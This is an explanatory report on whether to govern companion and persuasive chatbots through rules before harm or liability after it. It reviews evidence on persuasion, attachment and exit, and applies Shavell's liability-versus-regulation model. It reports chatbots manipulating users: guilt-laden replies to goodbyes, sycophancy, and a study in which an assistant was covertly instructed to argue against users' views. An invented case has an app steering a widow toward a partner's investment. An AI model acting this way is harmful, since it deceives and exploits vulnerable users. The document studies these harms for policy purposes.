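# Rules before harm or liability after it: governing persuasive and companion AI when the provider has the upper hand

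## What is the choice between acting before harm and acting after it?

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses like a person and can keep up a relationship with a user over many sessions. Apps such as Replika, Nomi and Character.AI are built around such relationships, offering characters with a name, a manner and a memory of earlier conversations. Persuasive chatbots are a looser group, because any system that can hold a conversation can also argue for a political view, a diagnosis or a purchase, whether or not the company behind it planned that. A chatbot that a user thinks of as a friend is well placed to persuade them. Several suicides and mental breakdowns have followed long conversations with such systems. Governments now have to decide whether to act before harm, by controlling what companies release and how they build it, or after harm, by making companies pay for it.

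### What the chatbots do, and for whom

A companion AI runs on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting likely words from patterns in a vast quantity of writing. The company trains the model further and gives it standing instructions that fix a personality. It then adds memory, a voice, and perhaps an avatar or romantic features, as Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello describe in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (2026). The product answers at any hour and rarely disagrees. Most users know that it is software but can feel attached anyway, which limits what a label reading "this is not a human" can achieve.

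About half of American adults use chatbots, and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission. The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who use AI for emotional support had used a chatbot marketed for companionship; the rest mostly used general assistants like ChatGPT. JCOTS concluded that policy gains nothing by separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use as companions.

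Legislators have still had to define which systems their laws cover. California's definition is based on what a system can do, and covers one that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots. New York exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help, so Fraser and colleagues find it unclear whether ChatGPT is covered.

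There is little evidence on how chatbots affect people, for either benefits or harms. JCOTS reviewed small, short studies in which chatbot users became less lonely, depressed or anxious. In one of them, on chatbots trained for mental health care, the gains had nearly disappeared by the third month. Another study examined the chat logs of 19 people who reported severe psychological harm, and found that when they disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56.4% of cases. Because all 19 had already been harmed, the logs show how bad conversations go but not how common they are. JCOTS found little evidence of population-wide causal effects but still recommended legislation, because some of the observed harms are extreme and the companies have not shown that they will confirm safety voluntarily.

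### Why "the AI side" means the provider

In law, a dispute over a chatbot's conduct is a dispute with the provider, the company that offers the chatbot. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer, Mr Moffatt, wrong information about fares, and he relied on it when he flew at the last minute. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, as the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) reported.

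The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still allows other defenses, including evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party shares the blame.

Some states instead deny that an AI system can be a legal person. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to recognise personhood in AI, along with weather, plants and bodies of water. Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* quotes Representative Maynard, who wants a similar law so that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*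 (2026) objects that such laws close a question about AI minds that researchers still regard as open. One can accept this objection and still hold the company liable, because a chatbot has no money to pay damages and the provider decides what the chatbot remembers, what it sells and how it responds when a user tries to log off.

The provider can be hard to identify, since the firm that runs an app is often not the firm that trained the model inside it. California places its duties on the "operator", meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users in the state. The European Union treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers under its new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and imposes liability without proof of fault. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the old rules will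 still govern products already on the market by then. The directive excludes "information", such as the contents of an e-book, so it is unclear whether it covers a chatbot's bad advice.

### Four points at which the law can step in

In law, an *ex ante* rule is a requirement that applies before any harm occurs. *Ex post* liability is an obligation to pay or make good that arises only after harm or wrongdoing, and a court or agency enforces it. The penalty for breaking an ex ante rule can come later. A state that fines a company in 2028 for skipping a safety assessment in 2027 is enforcing an ex ante rule, because the fine requires no victim. By contrast, an injured person who sues for damages has to prove the injury.

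The earliest point to act is **before release**. The strictest tool is a licence, without which the product cannot be released. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* surveys scholars who want something close to this, among them Carolyn Wheeler, who would have the US Food and Drug Administration regulate therapy chatbots as medical devices, and Chinmayi Sharma, who would license the engineers. A less strict tool is a risk assessment, in which the provider examines its own product and records what could go wrong and what it has done about it. China Daily reported that China's new rules on human-like AI services set up a system of security assessments and algorithm filing. Other laws set conditions for operating but require no permit. California's first chatbot statute, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot engage with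 users unless the operator maintains a suicide-prevention protocol. Twelve states had companion-chatbot laws by September 2026, and Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that these laws usually frame crisis protocols in this way.

**At entry**, the law can control who gets in. The usual tool is an age gate, which checks only the user's age, and only once. It depends on age assurance, which means any method of finding out a user's age or age band, from identity documents to estimates based on a face or on behaviour. Australia's online safety code ties the gate to the product's risk. A provider that judges its system highly likely to produce restricted material, such as self-harm content, must check ages. A provider that judges the risk to be medium may choose between an age gate and measures that make such output less likely.

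**During use**, the law can shape the conversation itself. Design rules set what the product does by default. New York, for example, requires the product to tell users that they are talking to a machine, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Monitoring rules go further by requiring the provider to watch for trouble and respond to it. OpenAI has voluntarily adopted a version of this, moving users to a less emotive model when its systems detect severe distress, though it admits that detecting distress reliably is the hard part. Monitoring is also hard to place on a timeline, because it comes before the injury but may come months into the relationship that leads to it.

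**After harm**, the law can impose damages, penalties or a recall. Damages compensate the injured person, penalties go to the state, and a recall takes the product off the market or forces the provider to change it. Damages don't require a special AI law. California, like most places, already makes everyone liable for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm they expect to pay for, but only if victims notice the harm, sue and have a fair chance of winning.

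Real regimes use several of these points together. Adam's Law, which California's governor signed on 10 September 2026, touches all four. From July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. It must also either determine every user's age or apply the child protections to everybody. Persistent memory and push notifications are off by default for children. Independent auditors check compliance, and both public prosecutors and children who suffer actual harm from a violation can sue, according to the official digest on CalMatters (2026). A California State Senate press release says children can sue only over violations involving crisis referrals, parental notice, default protections and prohibited outputs, so a missing audit is left to the prosecutors.

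The mix of rules before harm and liability after it varies from place to place. Fraser and colleagues found that the first New York and California statutes leaned on lawsuits by victims, which are costly, slow and stressful. Australia relies on a regulator that collects annual compliance reports and can seek penalties of up to A$49.9 million. OpenAI's own policies had the most developed measures against unhealthy attachment, but no outsider could enforce them. Legislators are therefore choosing how much to rely on prevention and how much on liability, and for which users. In the United States, the early rules mostly protect children, and in October 2026 New York added a ban on "unsafe" chatbot behaviour towards minors (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). Adults mostly get disclosures, a suicide protocol and the option of going to court.

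### What gives the provider the upper hand

That division makes sense if adults can look after themselves in a conversation with a chatbot. The case for protecting them earlier rests on power asymmetry, a lasting difference that lets the provider's system shape a user's choices more than the user can shape the provider's. The law can respond to the harm that follows from this difference or act on the difference itself. Legal scholars call the first kind of law harm rules and the second power rules. Under either approach, it helps to separate four kinds of power asymmetry, because a user can be strong in one respect and weak in another.

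The provider's plainest advantage is knowledge. A companion app can log months of conversation and build a long-term picture of the user's moods, fears and finances. The user knows almost nothing about how the system works or what its owner earns from her. Regulators also know less than the companies, which hold the data and test results that governments have to reconstruct slowly from outside. JCOTS calls this gap "information asymmetry".

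*Persuasive skill* is the ability to find words that will move a particular person. It is separate from knowledge of that person, since a good salesman can sell to a stranger. Training methods that reward pleasing answers push chatbots towards sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. This can make chatbots more persuasive, because people tend to trust whoever agrees with them.

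*Attachment* is one-sided. The user may come to depend on the chatbot for comfort, while the provider has a customer. JCOTS describes a six-month study in which people who began with practical tasks drifted into intimacy, and some into dependence and grief. Fraser and colleagues think commercial incentives favour this, because attachment keeps people talking and their conversations produce valuable data. They also warn against treating attached users as sick or deficient, a stereotype that the research they review does not support.

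Users may also find it *hard to leave*. A chatbot may respond to a goodbye with simulated sadness, or the exit button may be hard to find. Even without these obstacles, a user who quits can lose the character, the shared history and the daily routine all at once. The provider can also change the character at any time. When OpenAI toned down the emotional side of ChatGPT, users protested and reported a sense of loss, and the company brought the intimacy features back.

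### An invented case: the widow and the companion app

In an invented case, a 74-year-old widow talks every day for eight months to a companion app that remembers her bereavement. She spends $9,000 on in-app upgrades and gifts. The app then recommends an investment product sold by one of the provider's business partners. She invests $40,000 in it, and her daughter finds out afterwards.

All four asymmetries are present. The app has a record of her grief, and she knows far less about the provider or its arrangement with the partner. The app can tailor a recommendation to what it has stored about her. She talks to it every day, so its advice comes from something close to a friend, and giving it up would mean losing her only daily listener.

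The early rules would mostly not protect her. California's new risk assessment concerns harm to children. An age check would identify her as an adult, and if she never mentions suicide, the crisis protocol would not be triggered. However, if the provider decided not to check ages, it would have to give every user the child protections, and the app's long-term memory would be off unless someone turned it on.

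China has paid more attention to older users. Its rules strengthen protection for the elderly, and an earlier draft told providers to guide elderly users to name an emergency contact, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. The daughter would have been the obvious choice, but it's unclear whether anyone would have called her, because a woman of 74 buying virtual gifts doesn't look like an emergency.

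A different problem with remedies that come after harm is deciding what the harm was. She spent the $9,000 on things she chose and may have enjoyed. The $40,000 is easier to call an injury, but the facts don't show whether the investment was bad or whether the provider took a commission on it. She may not think anyone has wronged her, in which case the person with the complaint is her daughter, who was not a party to any of it.

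## How large is the advantage AI systems have over their users?

Researchers have measured the widow's four disadvantages unevenly. Several large experiments have tested how well chatbots persuade, and a few trials have tracked attachment for about a month each. There is little evidence on what the provider knows about its users or how hard it is to leave, beyond surveys and incidental findings from trials designed for other purposes.

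In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by lot to one chatbot or another, so a clear difference between the groups afterwards comes from the chatbot. A survey only shows which things occur together. If lonely people talk to chatbots more, the chatbots may have made them lonely, or they may have turned to chatbots because they were lonely.

### Persuasion when the conversation is about the subject

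*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial AI models with human persuaders of increasing skill. Each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software randomly paired participants with a human or an AI without telling them which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, and the researchers counted only the change in ratings beyond that group's.

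| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Added agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online survey workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | About three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | Eight more hours, with a tool showing what the AI would have said | 9.7 |
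| AI models | 6 | An instruction to persuade with information | About 13 |

The conditions favored the debaters, four of whom were world champions. They chose the issues that every human group then had to argue, and they earned more the closer they came to matching the AI. Even so, no individual human's estimated effect in the first two studies exceeded the AI's average. The debaters did slightly better with coaching, but the difference could be due to chance.

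Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. For both humans and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The AI's advantage therefore comes largely from volume, and a false claim adds to it about as much as a true one.

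The team also tested whether the AI's advantage extended to raising money. It recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was about three times that of the professional fundraisers, though each participant had only £1 at stake.

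When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. This decay protects a voter who is persuaded months before an election, but it does much less for someone who transfers her savings the same evening.

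Other experiments had similar results. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an American trial in which a six-minute chat moved support for presidential candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100. The smaller shift makes sense because people hold firmer views about candidates than about most policies.

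### Persuasion hidden in ordinary use

All of those experiments recruited people to sit through an attempt to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examined what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built an assistant much like ChatGPT, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks before the experiment itself began.

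For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version of the assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used the same assistant without the instruction. At the end, some of the second group had one open argument about basic income with a chatbot, as in earlier experiments.

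Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. When Velez and colleagues treated one of their questions as a ballot, the hidden persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift is indistinguishable from zero, because its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The 0.034 shift is only just distinguishable from zero.

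The 21 counts votes that change sides, so it can't be compared directly with the 13 that Hackenburg's team found. On the original five-point answer scale, the open conversation moved people by 0.49. The scale spans four steps, so the shift is about 12 points out of 100, roughly in line with the 13.

The hidden campaign failed partly because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw a mention, even though the researchers paid participants to chat and added economic news and conversation starters halfway through. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open argument. Even among people the message reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068, a fifth of the open conversation's, and the views of those who had more openings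 for it shifted no more.

So the gap between 1 and 21 is mostly due to attention. Secrecy seems to matter less, judging by a smaller test that the same team ran before the main experiment. The team gave the assistant a similar instruction to present social media favourably, and paid participants to discuss the topic with it. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. An undisclosed slant can work if the user is already talking about the subject.

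This is fairly reassuring for elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with its Claude chatbot in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterms. It is less reassuring for companion apps, where users usually talk about their own lives, and do so every day. If the widow asks her app what to do with her savings, she gives it the opening that the hidden campaign rarely got. None of these trials tested that situation, but the open conversation seems the closer comparison.

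Velez and colleagues also argue that the risk of losing users limits manipulation, because users may notice it and leave. People whose assistant had the hidden instruction rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. But this limit looks weak. The drop in willingness was about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale, and over the eight weeks these people sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the assistant just as much. The instruction also deliberately allowed only one brief mention per conversation. A provider that pushed harder might persuade more people, but also annoy more of them.

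### Attachment after four weeks

Attachment is harder to test because it takes time to form and researchers cannot ethically try to create a severe case. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a trial for the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford that comes close to an ideal test. They altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, so that they could raise or lower its friendliness. At its friendliest, the model joked, expressed feelings and claimed experiences of its own, while at its least friendly it was formal and distant.

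The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or politics, and to use a model that either could or could not draw on earlier chats.

Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones made people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also raised the feeling of being understood by 10 points and the intention to seek AI companionship by about 6. But the extra enjoyment they gave shrank over time. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting that outlasts liking, a pattern known from research on addiction.

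About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person develops this pattern. If the warm version also discusses personal matters, and the cold one politics, the figure is one in 11. Because the comparison is with a model the researchers deliberately made cold, these numbers do not give a rate for ordinary chatbots, and a month of shifting ratings is not a clinical diagnosis.

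Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5, and people were put off by the warmest version. Among 100 commercial and open models scored on the same scale, newer models were warmer than older ones, and the typical 2025 release scored 0.28. The warm versions had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who spent the month on personal conversations ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

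In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI gave 981 people ChatGPT for four weeks and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to a kind of topic. The differences between these groups were small. Voice users, for instance, ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a scale from 1 to 4. But this comparison adjusts for time spent, which differed between the groups and so may have been part of the effect.

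The more worrying result is that people who used the chatbot for longer each day finished the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. This is a correlation, because participants chose their own hours, and someone whose month was going badly may have talked more for that reason. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made anyone lonelier than they would otherwise have been. Older participants tended to end up more dependent, which bears on the widow's case, but this too is a correlation.

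The two trials had conflicting results on personal conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that such conversations increased reliance on the AI by 8.6 points out of 100, whereas Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence. Some of the conflict probably comes from differences in what the trials compared and measured. Kirk and colleagues compared personal conversations with policy debates, and their measure of reliance included acting on the AI's advice. Fang and colleagues compared them with conversations on freely chosen topics, and measured distress at separation and a sense of needing the chatbot. A person might well follow a chatbot's advice without being distressed at losing access to it.

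### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps earn more when people stay longer, so goodbyes are a good place to look for pressure. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) collected 200 replies from each of six apps to messages saying goodbye. The abstract describes these as real farewells, but the researchers simulated the users. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a short chat, and the researchers then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now".

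Two people read every reply and marked those that put emotional pressure on the user to stay, such as guilt, a hint of something interesting to come, or a role-played grab of the arm. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app that operates as a public benefit corporation, produced none. An audit of replies can't show whether a company chose this behaviour or the model picked it up from human writing, but the differences between the apps show that a provider can avoid it.

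The team then tested the effect on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received a randomly assigned reply. After a polite farewell from the companion, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. The most effective reply, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", kept them for 98 seconds and drew 3.6 further messages instead of 0.23. These are large multiples of a low baseline, and the extra time was under a minute and a half.

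De Freitas and colleagues traced the extra messages to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. In a sample of people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, so these replies worked against what the users wanted at that moment. They also hurt the provider, since a further experiment found that they made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. It is unclear how much they matter in daily use. In three other sets of chatbot conversations, only 12% to 23% contained a goodbye, and nobody has tested the tactic on someone who has been a user for eight months.

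### What people report about themselves

Surveys reach far more people than trials, and they cover the young, whom most trials leave out. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though this is only a correlation. Of the whole sample, 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if everyone without such a friend had used AI as a companion, about four in five companion users would still have one, which doesn't fit the idea that young people turn to chatbots because they lack friends.

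Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) reports a small poll of American adults. In it, 45% said their loneliness had not changed, 10% said it had improved and 5% said it had worsened. Most of the rest had never used a chatbot. People are poor judges of what caused a change in their mood, so this is weak evidence in either direction.

### Knowledge, money and the cost of leaving

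Surveys are better at recording what users disclose. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27% of American adults use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, and 39% of those have told it things they would not tell other people. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reported that nearly half of 11- to 25-year-olds surveyed in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. In the British trial, people's comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, and the warm versions increased it.

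Providers can also analyze what users tell them. Fang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over their participants' messages to detect signs of loneliness, vulnerability and dependence. A company with the same tools could track a user's state of mind from week to week.

It is less clear how much this knowledge adds to a provider's influence. Kirk and colleagues found mostly no effect from letting the model remember earlier chats, although participants noticed when it did. Warm versions seemed personalised to users even without memory. Argyle (2025) found that tailoring political messages to the reader added little to a single generic message. A debate experiment with 900 people found the opposite, and eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans* reported that GPT-4 was 81% more likely to shift opinions when it tailored its arguments. None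 of these tests gave the AI anything close to the months of personal disclosures that a companion app can store.

Providers can easily test on their users, and outsiders would find it hard to detect. The hidden campaign on basic income needed only one extra paragraph in the assistant's instructions and a few survey questions. Its participants had consented and knew they might see persuasive material. A provider could run the same comparison on its customers, but these studies do not record how often providers do so to study persuasion or attachment. They do describe ordinary training, in which developers typically tune models on the preferences people express after a single interaction. Kirk and colleagues point out that this is when warm models appeal most. Hackenburg's team kept most of its transcripts private, partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their persuasive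 effect to train a more persuasive model.

There is evidence that providers have a financial incentive to encourage attachment, but not that attachment increases their revenue. The apps in the goodbye audit earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and all but Flourish sold premium extras. None of the trials measured whether attached users spend more or whether a companion can steer them towards a purchase. The only spending decision in the trials involved the £1 bonus, and that money went to a charity.

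Two findings hint that some users would find it hard to leave. The same American survey, in a passage quoted by Shimabukuro (2026), found that 38% of companion users would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI. At the end of the British trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their model although it took them time, and sadness at parting rose mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access.

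A user can take some of what she has built up with one chatbot to another. Velez and colleagues asked people who already used a chatbot to bring a handoff document, in which the old assistant described their preferences for the new one. Such a document might carry over the widow's interests and her husband's name, but probably not the character she has talked to every day. No trial has followed people who quit a companion after many months to find out what they lost or how long it troubled them.

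Nor has anyone measured the disadvantages in combination. The persuaders in Hackenburg's experiments were strangers to the participants, and the researchers note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. The nearest evidence comes from the basic income trial, where participants who already trusted the assistant moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the rest by 0.021. That difference could easily be due to chance.

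## When does economic theory favour rules before harm over damages after it?

Measuring a chatbot's advantage over its users doesn't determine when the law should intervene. A provider that expects to pay for the harm it causes can choose the cheapest way to prevent it. The case for rules set before harm occurs begins when the provider doesn't expect to pay. Economists of accident law have worked out in some detail when that happens and when a regulator would do better.

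Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School gave the standard account in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in 1984). He argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four things: whether the firm or the public authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay in full for the harm, how likely the firm is to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

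### The model

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) includes knowledge, ability to pay and the chance of a suit in a model of accidents, and discusses running costs separately. A firm spends x dollars on care, meaning anything that makes an accident less likely. Each extra dollar reduces the chance of an accident, p(x), by less than the one before. An accident does h dollars of harm. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)·h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that level, one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. Firms differ in how much harm they could do, so the more dangerous ones should spend more on care.

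Under liability, a firm minimises a different sum: x + p(x)·q·min(h, y). Here q is the chance that someone sues after being harmed, y is the firm's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of harm and assets, because nobody can collect more than the firm has. If every victim sues and the firm can always pay, the two sums are identical and liability alone produces the ideal level of care. Otherwise the firm treats the harm as smaller than it is and spends too little. Each firm still knows how dangerous its own product is, so riskier firms spend more than safer ones until the harm exceeds their assets.

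Under regulation, every firm must meet a fixed standard of care before it can operate, even if it has few assets or is unlikely to be sued. The regulator knows the range of risks across the industry but not which firm poses which, so it must set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the care that would suit a firm of average danger, but it makes safer firms spend too much on care and lets more dangerous firms spend too little. Regulation beats liability if firms expect to avoid paying for most of the harm they cause, or if they are so alike that one standard fits them all fairly well.

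### The worked example, and why both tools together often win

Shavell illustrated this with firms whose potential harm is spread evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. The chance of an accident is p(x) = e^(−0.1x), where x is the dollars spent on care, so each additional $10 cuts it by about 63%. The ideal spending is then 10 times the natural logarithm of a tenth of the harm, or about $69 for the least dangerous firm and $92 for the most dangerous. The best uniform standard is $86.12, the ideal for a firm of average danger, whose potential harm is $55,000.

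He compared liability with that standard under three combinations of assets and suits. In the table, cost means care plus expected harm, averaged over all the firms.

| Each firm's assets | Chance of a suit | Cost under liability alone | Cost under the $86.12 standard alone | Best standard if liability also applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $94.73 | $96.13 | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $96.17 | $96.13 | $76 |
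| $60,000 | 50% | $99.44 | $96.13 | $86.12 |

Shavell judged liability better than the standard when firms have $70,000 and a 65% chance of being sued, but the two approaches' costs differ there by only four cents, so they are effectively tied. Liability is clearly better when firms are richer and more likely to be sued, and the standard is clearly better in the opposite case.

When firms face both a safety standard and liability, the regulator can usually set a lower standard than it would without liability. If firms have $80,000 of assets and a 90% chance of being sued, a $70 standard changes the behaviour only of those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm, because the rest already spend more than $70 for fear of being sued. The regulator therefore no longer has to burden safe firms in order to restrain dangerous ones. With $60,000 of assets and a 50% chance of suit, the threat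 of suits is too weak to push any firm's spending above the $86.12 standard, so adding liability changes nothing.

Using both rules and liability therefore works better than using either alone whenever liability works imperfectly but not too badly, though the gain can be small. With $70,000 and 65%, it is only about ten cents per firm. Shavell thought that actual law roughly matches the theory, since many risky activities face both kinds of control and a firm that meets its regulatory requirements can still lose a lawsuit.

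### What happens when few victims sue

His figures assume that at least half of all victims sue, which looks far too high for some chatbot harms. Suppose half of injured users notice that something went wrong, half of those trace it to the chatbot, half of those go to court, and two in five of those win. The provider then pays for one harm in 20, so q is 0.05.

For a provider of average danger, with h at $55,000 and ample money to pay, ideal care is still about $86. With q at 0.05, the provider treats the harm as $2,750 and spends only about $56. The chance of harm rises twentyfold, from 1 in 5,500 to 1 in 275. Expected harm rises from $10 to $200, of which the provider expects to pay only $10. Even a provider that could do $100,000 of harm would spend just $62, so liability would add nothing to a uniform standard of $86.12.

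For firms that can always pay damages, the uniform standard does better than liability once q drops below about 0.6. This threshold depends on how badly the standard fits individual firms. If the regulator could sort firms into a safer half and a more dangerous half, with standards of about $81 and $90, regulation would do better whenever q was below about 0.73. Australia's online safety code similarly ties age checks to the risk of the product.

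These figures are illustrative, and nobody has estimated p(x) for a chatbot. The example's steep curve makes a $30 cut in care look disastrous, and a flatter curve would move the crossover.

If an injurer pays for only a fraction q of the harm it does, courts could in principle restore the right incentive by raising damages for a harm h to h divided by q (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*). For the provider above, that means $1.1 million for each $55,000 injury. A court would need to know how many similar harms never reached it, which is hard to learn when the victims themselves don't know they were harmed. A small company might also be unable to pay that much.

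### Who knows more about the risk

In Shavell's model, the provider's superior knowledge favours liability, although people often cite it as the main reason to regulate chatbots. This is because the relevant comparison is between the provider and the regulator. Shavell doubted that an authority could know much about the chance that a particular tree, felled in a particular backyard, would hit the neighbour's garage. Similarly, a chatbot provider has the logs and test results, and liability lets it choose the safeguards. A regulator has less information and so writes cruder rules. New York, for example, requires the same reminder every three hours for a user passing a dull evening and for one who has stopped seeing her friends.

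The user's ignorance affects a different part of the model, q. A user who doesn't realise that a companion has steered her won't sue, which favours regulation. So the provider's knowledge can support liability if officials lack it, or regulation if users do.

Regulators can know more than firms. In Shavell's extended model, only the regulator can see part of the harm, and firms have $80,000 of assets and a 90% chance of being sued. The firms expect the hidden part to average $10,000. If it is really $20,000, the best standard to combine with liability rises from $70 to $81. If it is zero, the regulator should set no standard, because the firms are already more careful than they need to be.

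A public body that pools data from many chatbot providers, or pays for a trial like the British one on warm and cold models, could likewise find an effect that no single company has looked for. The economic model also takes firms' knowledge as given, whereas a provider has to choose to study whether its product makes people dependent. If it expects few lawsuits, it has little financial reason to do so.

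### Whether the provider can pay

Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it causes. This problem is more likely to affect small companion apps than large AI companies, which can pay for most individual injuries. It could also affect a large company if one model update, which can reach all users within days, injured many of them at once. Shavell's examples of losses that exceed a firm's assets include the mass use of drugs with harmful side-effects.

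In an earlier survey, also called *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) reviewed the remedies. The law can make a second party liable if that party has some control over the one that does the damage. A developer whose model runs inside a small company's app might qualify, though each extra defendant adds legal expense. The law can also require insurance, which works well if insurers can see how careful the firm is and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, insurance may make the firm less careful. An insurer could check whether an app has a crisis protocol, but it would find it much harder to inspect how the app talks to a lonely user in the eighth month of use.

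The state could also tax expected harm, which a firm can often afford even when it couldn't pay for the harm itself. If a release of pollution has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage, a firm with $100,000 can pay a $10,000 tax. But the state has to estimate expected harm in advance, and it can't yet do so for chatbots. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, concludes that the law should use liability fully and add a tax only to make up for suits nobody brings.

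### Whether anyone will sue

Harm from chatbots looks least like harm from ordinary accidents on this question. A pedestrian knows that a car has hit her, but people in the persuasion experiments could barely spot invented facts, and a hidden slant did not lower their trust. The widow may think of her app as a friend who suggested an investment.

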